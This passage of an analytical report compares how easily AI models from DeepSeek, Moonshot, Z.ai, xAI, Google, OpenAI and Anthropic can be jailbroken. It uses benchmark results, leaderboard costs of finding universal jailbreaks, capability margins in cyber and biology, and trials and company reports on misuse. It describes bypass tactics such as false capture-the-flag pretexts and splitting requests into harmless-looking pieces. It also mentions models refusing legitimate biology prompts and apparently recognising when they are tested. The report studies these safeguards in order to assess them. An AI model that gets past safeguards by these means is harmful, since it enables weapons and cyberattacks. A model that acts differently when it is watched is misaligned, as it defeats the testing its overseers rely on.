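The American figures include whatever filters those companies used. On plain questions, R1 without DeepSeek's filter was only slightly worse than GPT-4o. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, R1 alone gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o, while R1 with the filter gave them less often than any of the American models. The filter did this mostly by turning requests away, 87% of them in the jailbreak test. It also turned away 27% of the plain questions, against 6% for R1 alone. DeepSeek chose both the questions and the jailbreaks, and its filter might do worse against attacks that its engineers had not collected.

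The 12%, 94% and 100% are therefore compatible. The 12% is for the 70-billion-parameter version, on requests that used persuasion but no dedicated jailbreak. The 94% is for R1-0528 with one common jailbreak, and CAISI ran the model from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The 100% is for the original R1 against a program that searched for a jailbreak suited to each request. DeepSeek's 85.9% is just below the last two figures and reasonably consistent with them. Somebody typing the same requests into DeepSeek's own app would probably have succeeded much less often.

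An attacker can choose among all of these, so the unfiltered figures determine the floor, provided the attacker can get access to an unfiltered copy. Although R1 could be downloaded, running the full model was difficult in early 2025. Arrieta and colleagues couldn't run it on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory and a professional graphics card. Anyone who couldn't rent bigger machines would have had to use a weaker distilled version, DeepSeek's filtered app, or another company's service that offered the full R1 without adding the filter DeepSeek recommended.

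### Whether the answers were any use

Most of these tests record only whether a model answered, and some of the answers they count as failures have little to do with serious harm. HarmBench, for example, includes requests for copyrighted text, and a model that supplies song lyrics fails that item just as it would fail one about malware. When DeepSeek ran the benchmark itself, R1 got a safety score of 35 out of 100 without the filter and 89 with it. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the poor result partly to questions about intellectual property, such as a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

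A model can also answer a risky question without doing harm, for instance by explaining why the premise is wrong. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, R1 did not refuse about a third of the risky questions, yet none of its answers counted as harmful. A low refusal rate may sometimes mean only that a model tends to discuss risky subjects.

Zhou and colleagues, unlike most researchers, tried to measure how much the unsafe answers would help. They took policy-related requests to which both R1 and V3 had given unsafe answers, and had two scoring models rate how helpful each answer was. R1's answers got higher ratings, apparently because they were more detailed and better organised. In the simulated phishing conversations, another model rated R1's ability to manipulate at 2.9 out of 5, against 2.2 for V3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model's unsafe answers become more harmful as its reasoning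 improves. This is plausible, but a scoring model that rewards detail and structure might still give a high rating to a laboratory procedure with a wrong step.

Researchers could directly check one kind of harmful output, jailbreaks. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports that R1 could write jailbreaks that worked on R1 itself and on small safety-trained models from Google and Meta. A permissive model may therefore make stricter models easier to jailbreak, as well as being an alternative to them. But the two other targets were small open-weight models, and the result doesn't show how well R1's jailbreaks would have worked against a hosted service with filters.

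Anthropic judged that R1 was permissive about biological weapons but not yet dangerous. In the same ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that he didn't think the models of the day were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might become so later that year or the next. By September, Clark reported that R1-0528 was about as good at biology as the original R1 and that neither created materially new national security risks. So R1 met the first of the four conditions, that a permissive model exists, but on this evidence failed the second, that the model is capable enough to help cause the harm. If Amodei was right about the other models too, their refusals weren't preventing much harm in biology then either. The tests of R1 did establish that a developer could release a model close to the frontier with almost no protection in this domain, and nothing stopped it from doing the same with a more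 dangerous one.

### The testers' interests

Nearly everyone who tested R1 had something to gain from the result. Cisco sells a product called AI Defense, and in its article it recommends that businesses buy third-party protection. Enkrypt AI, another security company, reported that R1 easily produced hate speech, threats and potentially criminal material. Its chief executive recommended guardrails and continuous monitoring, according to Capacity's *DeepSeek 'highly vulnerable' to generating harmful content, study reveals*. The academic work also had ties to industry. Zhou's team included Cisco researchers and had some Cisco funding, and Arrieta's team got early access to o3-mini through OpenAI's safety testing programme. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Clark gave the biology figures in a document that includes a request to Congress for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

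CAISI was in the most awkward position, because it was a government body grading a rival country's products. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The announcement lists the jailbreak results alongside findings on price, performance and Chinese Communist Party narratives, all of them unfavourable to DeepSeek. This doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, but it is a reason to look for confirmation from someone with the opposite interest.

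It is well established that R1's trained refusals often failed under jailbreaks. DeepSeek's own paper reports that the bare model gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbroken questions, even though the company had an incentive to make R1 look safe.

The size of the American models' advantage is less certain. The share of jailbreaks that worked on them was 8% in CAISI's test, between 12% and 30% in DeepSeek's, and 57% in Zhou and colleagues' test, where o3-mini was the only American model. Some of this range comes from differences in the models tested, but the testers also chose different jailbreaks, and that choice leaves plenty of room for a tester's interests to affect the result. FAR.AI responded to the alarm about R1 within days. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported that safeguards were also easy to remove from leading American models that customers could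 fine-tune, including GPT-4o.

R1 was thus one of several models whose safeguards a determined person could defeat, and it increased the capability available to such a person mainly because it was more capable than the others. Scores on doctoral-level science questions give a rough measure of the increase. DeepSeek's V3, which was already available and about as easy to jailbreak as R1 in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, scored 59.1%, while R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. If those scores are any guide to dangerous capability, which is a large assumption, R1's release cut the protected margin, measured as o1's lead over the DeepSeek model, from about 17 points to about 4.

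## Tests that compare developers on both safeguards and capability

A permissive model can give only as much harmful help as its capabilities allow. Most of R1's testers measured its refusals but not its dangerous skills, so the margin of about 4 points had to come from a general science test. In 2026, government institutes and independent groups began testing both refusals and dangerous skills in the same models.

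*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from FAR.AI, explains why models need to be tested both with and without their safeguards. Testing with safeguards shows whether they work, and testing without them shows what an attacker would get if the safeguards failed. Most companies publish only one of the two results.

A recent test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra covered both safeguards and capability. Before the model's release in November, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, several versions of it. One had no biological safeguards, one had its classifiers switched off, and others had all safeguards on. SecureBio reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the versions with all safeguards on refused every request for help evading biosecurity screening. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused, which revealed a weakness in the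 model's own training that didn't show when the classifiers were on. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request without classifiers. Few outsiders get this kind of access, and most comparisons between developers are made with less.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues) compared four hosted models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. It didn't measure capability, but each model was its developer's flagship, so none was too weak to be harmful.

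The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. It built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester built 500 more by hand. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one domain. Universal jailbreaks are a better measure of danger than a single harmful answer, because someone building a weapon has many questions and a universal jailbreak works on most of them.

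| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Roughly three in four of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding one for Grok at $24 for cyber requests alone. These costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. They are still the closest thing to real values for s_i, the formal model's term for the cost of unlocking an AI model.

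All four developers are American and all four models are hosted, so permissive models are not limited to Chinese or open-weight ones. A developer's next model may not be stricter. Timm and colleagues also tested Grok 4.3, and random search found more universal jailbreaks for its successor, Grok 4.5. The newer model improved only in biology, where the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from ten to zero.

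Finding no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of strong safeguards in biology than in cyber. The team used another AI model to grade the answers and checked 600 of the grades by hand. The grader rarely marked a harmless answer as harmful, but it missed about a third of the real successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyber. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Grok 4.5 probably did improve on Grok 4.3, though, because ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 reached 75% despite the missed successes.

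The zeros for Claude and GPT have a different limitation, which is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses. These attacks cost more but can work especially well against the most robust models, so a well-funded group might still get past the safeguards. The test better reflects what an amateur could do, and refusals are mainly supposed to stop amateurs.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard follows the same logic. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date defences so that no listed or easily found jailbreak reliably gets usable help with a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack. Meeting the standard doesn't prove that a model is secure. The two models that held up drew on more than a year of work on layered defences. Timm and colleagues recommend that the other developers add separate filters on requests and answers, and monitor their models' reasoning.

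The researchers also ran into the problem they were studying. They used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write hundreds of dangerous requests, and they used other open-weight models to rate the requests because proprietary models often refused.

### GLM-5.2 and the wording of a request

Three weeks before FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on the most capable open-weight model of the time. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers without any filter, as an attacker could. In the safeguard tests, it compared this unfiltered GLM-5.2 with American models as the public gets them, including their filters.

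GLM-5.2 looked fairly strict in CAISI's first test, which used 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, a model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. A task can take up to 300 messages, and nothing in it is openly malicious. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten. That is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still get through ten without a refusal about one time in 18. But it is enough to conclude that GLM-5.2 usually helps with these tasks.

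GLM-5.2 refuses people who say they are attacking somebody, so an attacker can get the exploit by leaving that out. A developer can't easily close this gap by training the model to refuse more, because security researchers make the same requests in the same words. To tell the two groups apart, the developer would need to know who is asking, and Z.ai can't check the identity of someone running a downloaded copy.

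GLM-5.2's safeguards were weaker on biology, even against plain requests. It answered more of CAISI's sensitive questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI graded how fully the models answered and did not check whether the answers were right.

The other half of the assessment measured capability. For these tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off.

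| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The best American model led GLM-5.2 by 36 and 31 points on the two cyber tests, but by only 8.5 and 4 points on the science tests. GLM-5.2's refusals were also weakest in biology, compared with those of the leading models. General science questions are a poor substitute for a test of weapon-making skill, so these results are only weak evidence that the floor is higher, relative to the best models, in biology than in cyber.

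On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.5 leads GLM-5.2 by about as much as o1 led R1 in early 2025, roughly 4 points, but the relative difference in errors is much larger. R1 made only about a sixth more errors than o1, while GLM-5.2 made nearly twice as many as GPT-5.5. Near the top of the scale, a lead of a few points can mean a large difference in reliability, which matters for a long procedure where one mistake ruins the result.

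### The protected margin after Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 was the leading open-weight model for about a month, until Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Kimi K3 therefore met the first condition in this domain, that a permissive model exists, without a jailbreak.

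Besides ExploitBench, the institutes used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The next table shows the results and the difference between the leading American models' scores and the open-weight models' scores. The 76.2% figure comes from The Decoder.

| | ExploitBench score | Average steps completed in The Last Ones |
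|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Margin with GLM-5.2 as the floor | 52 points | 17.5 steps |
| Margin with Kimi K3 as the floor | 44 points | 11.5 steps |

A single release thus took away about a third of the margin on the network attack, but only about a sixth on exploits. (GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score differs a little from the one in CAISI's earlier assessment.)

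Here too, the testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. That is the right way to measure the upper end of the protected margin, which is meant to be the help those safeguards block. But with the safeguards on, a member of the public could not get 28.5 steps of help simply by asking.

How much the margin protects depends on the attack. The most serious result in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. For an attack that needs a new exploit of that kind, American developers were still withholding almost all of the necessary capability when their models refused.

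For an attack on a small, badly defended network, they were withholding much less. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. At a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't prevent further ones, as was the case in the simulation, which had no active defenders and didn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. A company that watches its network might stop the attacker after the first failed attempt. One success in ten attempts is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

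The margins in the table rest on the assumption that attackers can't use any American model, but FAR.AI had just jailbroken Grok 4.5 for $24. If Grok is better than Kimi K3 at writing exploits, it becomes the baseline for anyone who can jailbreak it, and the true margin is smaller. FAR.AI tested the jailbreaks only on chat answers, so they may not keep working through a long hacking task. The figures of 44 points and 11.5 steps are best read as upper limits.

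#### The margin in months

CAISI also measures the gap in time, by finding which earlier American model a Chinese model matches. Overall, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cyber skills, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5, putting it eight months behind.

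DeepSeek's own benchmark results put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI is part of a rival government, but its estimate is probably better because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek couldn't have trained on. Still, the difference between the two estimates shows how much the estimated lag depends on who picks the tests.

A lag of a few months can be a large gap in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber skills when it came out, and five weeks later it trailed the newest American models by 52 points on ExploitBench.

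CAISI's overall scale helps translate this into chances of success. It rates GPT-5.5 at 1260 and V4 Pro at 800, and each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. On an easier task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 88% of the time. By this measure, stricter developers' refusals protect fairly well against attacks that the best models can barely carry out, but hardly at all against attacks that those models carry out routinely.

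### DeepSeek V4 Pro, with and without guardrails

DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every time FAR.AI asked it directly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, so it would have scored perfectly on many of the simpler refusal tests. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine found that with jailbreaks, it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain. One of the jailbreaks had circulated on social media for DeepSeek's previous model and worked unchanged on V4 Pro. An attacker would need about 15 minutes to use it.

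FAR.AI also found that the jailbroken V4 Pro kept nearly all of its usual skill on biology, chemistry and coding tests, so an attacker could get something close to the GPT-5-level ability that CAISI had measured. FAR.AI ran its attacks through DeepSeek's official programming interface, not on a downloaded copy. DeepSeek had reported that a filter on its hosted service cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4%. Any filter running on V4 Pro's interface in spring 2026 did little against FAR.AI's attacks.

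DeepSeek has since improved. It commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate the August version of V4 Pro, and Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) in November. The two agreed the fee in advance and, according to Concordia AI, DeepSeek had no say in the findings. Concordia AI tested dangerous capabilities and safeguards together, and compared the model with its April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

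V4 Pro's safety had improved substantially since April, but its safety score still fell by 40 to 65 points out of 100 when the testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model. Adding guardrails around the model restored 18 to 47 points of robustness, with the largest gain in biology. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

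The improvement may do little to raise the minimum level of protection, because the guardrails don't come with the downloaded weights. Concordia AI also found V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight model in all five areas it tested, including cyberattack, biology and chemistry. An attacker able to run any of these models would therefore choose a better one, and wouldn't be affected by DeepSeek's safeguards however good they became. The safeguards protect only against people who would use DeepSeek's own service because it is cheap and familiar.

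Moonshot's newest model has the same weakness. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine report that K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and up to 99.4% of those with a jailbreak added. Chinese developers have evidently learned to train models to refuse direct harmful requests, which R1 often answered, but a simple attack still defeats the refusals of V4 Pro and K3.1 Pro.

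But Moonshot has also tried to limit what the model can do once someone gets past its refusals. It removed cyber-related material from the data and exercises used to train K3.1 Pro, as ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) describes, and said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If this worked, the model gives everyone less hacking ability than it otherwise would have, including people who jailbreak it. But the method depends on the missing skill being hard to restore, and K3.1 Pro kept its general coding ability, which is much of what a hacker needs. The method also doesn't limit what the model can do in chemistry and biology.

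### Refusals that change after release

The owner of a hosted model can change its safeguards at any time, so the ranking of developers can change without a new release. SecureBio tracks these changes with a benchmark of 542 biology prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them and answer the other 144, which are harmless or close to the boundary.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts at first and 74% when SecureBio ran the test again in July. Almost all of the new refusals came from a filter rather than the model, which suggests Google had added or tightened one. FAR.AI tested Gemini at about the same time and found 18 universal jailbreaks by random search, so a filter that catches more plain requests may still be easy to get around.

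xAI moved the other way. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) records that Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, again because of changes in the filters. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed near 99% throughout.

This strictness also affected legitimate users. On 29 October, Opus 5.5 answered only 37% of the prompts it should have answered. Anthropic had raised this to 57% a week later, with the model still refusing nearly all of the hazardous prompts. In the original study, *BioTIER* (2026), Claude models refused more hazardous prompts than the other models did, but also more legitimate ones. The permissive group included older Gemini and GPT models as well as models from Meta, DeepSeek and France's Mistral.

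A model can also look strict because it is compared with permissive models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam ranked second among 13 models by refusing 64.6% of hazardous prompts. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 would both have refused far more if they had been included.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* comes close to endorsing the objection. It estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability, and concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. That seems right for anything open-weight models can already do. But the safeguards still delay access to capabilities that open-weight models lack, and the next four months may be when a model first becomes able to guide a beginner through making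 a weapon.

The newest models from OpenAI and Google have held up fairly well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that runs public jailbreaking competitions, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a weapon:

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

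In Gray Swan's competition that month, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American chip company Nvidia, was the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%. An attacker can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, 20 of them would break the Nvidia model 91% of the time and the OpenAI model 6% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures and providers may suspend their accounts, but the differences between developers clearly matter more than one would guess from the small percentages.

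xAI's later models are harder to place. The biology software company LatchBio tested Grok 4.6 on both halves and found it near the top on biological skill. It was also the only model in the comparison to refuse more than half of the disguised harmful requests while answering more than half of the routine ones. Unlike with Grok 4.7, most of the refusals came from the model itself. This is much better than Grok 4.5's record on the leaderboard, but the two tests used different requests and attacks, so they can't show how much xAI had improved.

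### The missing comparisons

Calculating the floor properly would require every relevant model's score on the same dangerous tasks and the cost of unlocking each model. Testers have collected only some of this data. FAR.AI measured the cost of jailbreaking four hosted models but didn't test their capabilities. CAISI tested American and Chinese models' capabilities without estimating how much it would cost to get past their safeguards.

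Biology has the largest gap. SecureBio tracks both biological skills and safeguards for models from nine companies, and reports that the leading models have outscored human experts on its tests. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro also outscored experts on some benchmarks, and judged that it may lower the knowledge barrier for certain tasks, such as working out why a laboratory experiment failed. These results make it likely that permissive models are now of some use to a would-be biological attacker. Anthropic had doubted that this was true of R1. The results don't establish that a beginner could finish a weapon with a model's help, because benchmarks measure answers and the beginner would also have to do the laboratory work.

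The ranking of developers also depends on the attack. Cisco tested 15 models with single prompts and then with conversations in which the attacker kept pressing. The attacks' success rate ranged from 2% to 65% with single prompts and from 8% to 88% in conversations, and the order of the models changed. The rate rose by more than 54 points for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast but fell for three of Amazon's models. Someone who tested only single prompts could therefore name the wrong company as the most permissive. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) partly deals with this by combining five evaluations, one of which uses common jailbreaks, but a model with a good average can still be vulnerable to one attack, and attackers will use the one that works.

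Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) covers a study of the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by the Chinese group Fangcun AI, which warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The study tested whether the model obeys its user and accepts being shut down, so it provides little evidence about misuse. But if a model also refuses more often when it recognises a refusal test, its real compliance rate is higher than the published one.

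The most useful test of an open-weight model would use a copy with its refusals removed. CAISI instead tested every model, including GLM-5.2, with its trained refusals in place, and described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. Removing the refusals might also damage the model's skills, in which case an attacker would have to choose between a willing model and a fully capable one. This loss of skill is worth measuring for each new release, because it determines how much an open-weight model's own refusals can limit the capability available to attackers.

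## Evidence on whether refused users go to another provider

A user refused by one model could switch to another, rephrase the request, search the web or give up. The objection assumes that they switch. If most would-be attackers gave up instead, a strict developer's refusals would prevent harm even with an equally capable permissive model available.

No published experiment seems to have followed refused users from one provider to another. The closest evidence comes from trials that gave people several models at once, companies' reports on the misuse they caught, and legitimate users' accounts of what they did after a refusal.

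### Trials that offered several models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested how much AI helps beginners with difficult biology questions. SecureBio and the data company Scale AI ran the study jointly. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked either with the web alone or with the web and a tool that connected them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between the two conditions, and 47 with programming experience each worked in one. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

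Access to AI raised accuracy about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is an odds ratio. On a test of practical virology, beginners with AI scored 27.7%, beginners without it 5.1%, and experts without it 22.2%. However, the beginners had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had at most 30.

Refusals don't seem to have bothered the participants much. According to the study's abstract, 89.6% of those with AI "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 89.6% is the share whose written notes contained no complaint about safety filters. The researchers asked participants to write about their experience, including any moments when the AI was unhelpful or frustrating, but didn't ask about safeguards. They then used a language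 model to search the notes for complaints. The same analysis found mentions of refusals for 25% of participants with AI and 22% of those without it, who had no model to refuse them, so the coding was evidently noisy.

The researchers didn't record whether anyone changed models after a refusal. Switching would have taken almost no effort, because the tool offered every model in one place without a new account. Participants were already comparing models to check answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe.

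One task asked participants for a multi-step plan for constructing a virus. The researchers also gave it to four models working alone. Two refused most or all of the prompts, so a user with access to all four could still have asked the other two. But participants with AI did no better on this task than those without. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that this was because everyone had received the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to add.

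Scale AI concludes that refusals may be insufficient because users can easily recognise them and find a way around. It suggests that models could instead give plausible but wrong answers to high-risk questions. A user who didn't know that a model had refused would have no reason to try another. But the study didn't test the idea, and a user who compares several models might notice that one answer is odd. The developer would also give false biology to any legitimate researcher whose question its filter wrongly flagged as high-risk.

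A cybersecurity trial provides better data on what people do after a refusal. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the trial, which was run at the research institute RAND for UK AISI. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks, and half of the participants used leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Half of those with AI met refusals. Of the refused users, 40%, or about one in five of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer, and the rest needed fewer.

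Although they count follow-ups rather than switches between models, these figures suggest that many refused users ask again. Participants in an official trial had no reason to fear a ban or the police, so real attackers may be less persistent. If asking again usually works, a user has little need for a permissive developer, because the strict developer's own model already limits how much protection refusals provide.

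The AI gave these participants only limited help. Aguirre and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in completing a whole attack, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. That result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from plain prompts that required no hacking knowledge.

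RAND needed no jailbreak for this because the challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which people practise on deliberately vulnerable systems. There is little reason for a model to refuse to help a student with one. An attacker who passes off a real target as an exercise might get the same help without changing provider.

### What a beginner gains by switching

Refused users have more reason to look for another model if it would help them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models help novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the web, and the other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ran without safety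 classifiers, and participants could switch between them freely, so the AI group was roughly in the position of refused users who had found a more permissive provider.

AI didn't help the participants much. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

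So few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a useful effect. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

One interpretation was that beginners lack hands-on skill, which no chatbot can supply. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, also argues that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, found that the models' advice was part of the problem. The reanalysis used the participants' notebooks for one task, which involved choosing pieces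 of DNA and a method of joining them before any bench work.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. According to the notebooks, many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their final attempt, which makes the success rate at the bench as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

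A beginner who switched to a permissive model in mid-2025 therefore probably gained little, but one who switches now may gain more. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out after the trial ended. So the best permissive models are probably better now than the ones these participants used.

The British government's AI Security Institute had already reported more worrying results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute's internal studies also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

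People with some training may benefit even more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that users with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. They would also be better at telling whether an unfamiliar permissive model gives accurate answers about biology, so they have more to gain from switching and are less likely to choose a poor model.

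### Attackers who stayed with strict providers

Company reports describe people who kept using a strict provider's model when more permissive ones were available. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The group broke the work into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company. Capable Chinese open-weight models were already free to download, and the group could have run one without an American company monitoring its use.

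Two other reports from that autumn record the refusal itself, and in both the refused users stayed with the provider and changed what they asked for. Google described a user with apparent links to China who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system. When Gemini declined, the user claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, got the help, and used the same pretext again for other work. OpenAI described Russian-speaking malware developers who, after ChatGPT refused their direct requests, asked for innocent-looking components and assembled the malware themselves.

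One possible reason they stayed is that the model was more capable. In CAISI's tests, open-weight models lagged furthest behind on difficult cyber tasks, so a serious group may accept some risk of discovery to use a better model. If that is why they stayed, a strict developer that improves its safeguards forces such a group to use a weaker model or get past the new safeguards.

Convenience is another explanation for why the attackers stayed with Claude Code. It comes as a working agent, while a downloaded model needs extra software to connect it to files and commands. Better safeguards would still hinder an attacker who stays for convenience, but less each year as companies make open-weight models easier to run. Habit probably plays a part too, since people who use a model for ordinary programming will tend to try it first for an attack. Or the attackers may have stayed because a false story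 was enough to get the help they wanted. In that case, their staying is weak evidence of what they would do if the story stopped working.

### Attackers who used other models

Other offenders used several models or chose one with fewer restrictions. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a Russian influence operation had used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. In November, Google described malware that used an open-weight model from Alibaba to write commands for stealing files. The malware, which Google attributed to Russian military intelligence, reached the model through an online service run by Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place people share open-weight models.

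Neither case shows a refused user switching. The influence operation combined tools that did different jobs, and the malware's creators may have chosen Alibaba's model because it was cheap or easy to reach. The cases do show that experienced offenders will use more than one company's models, so they would probably know where to go if one model refused.

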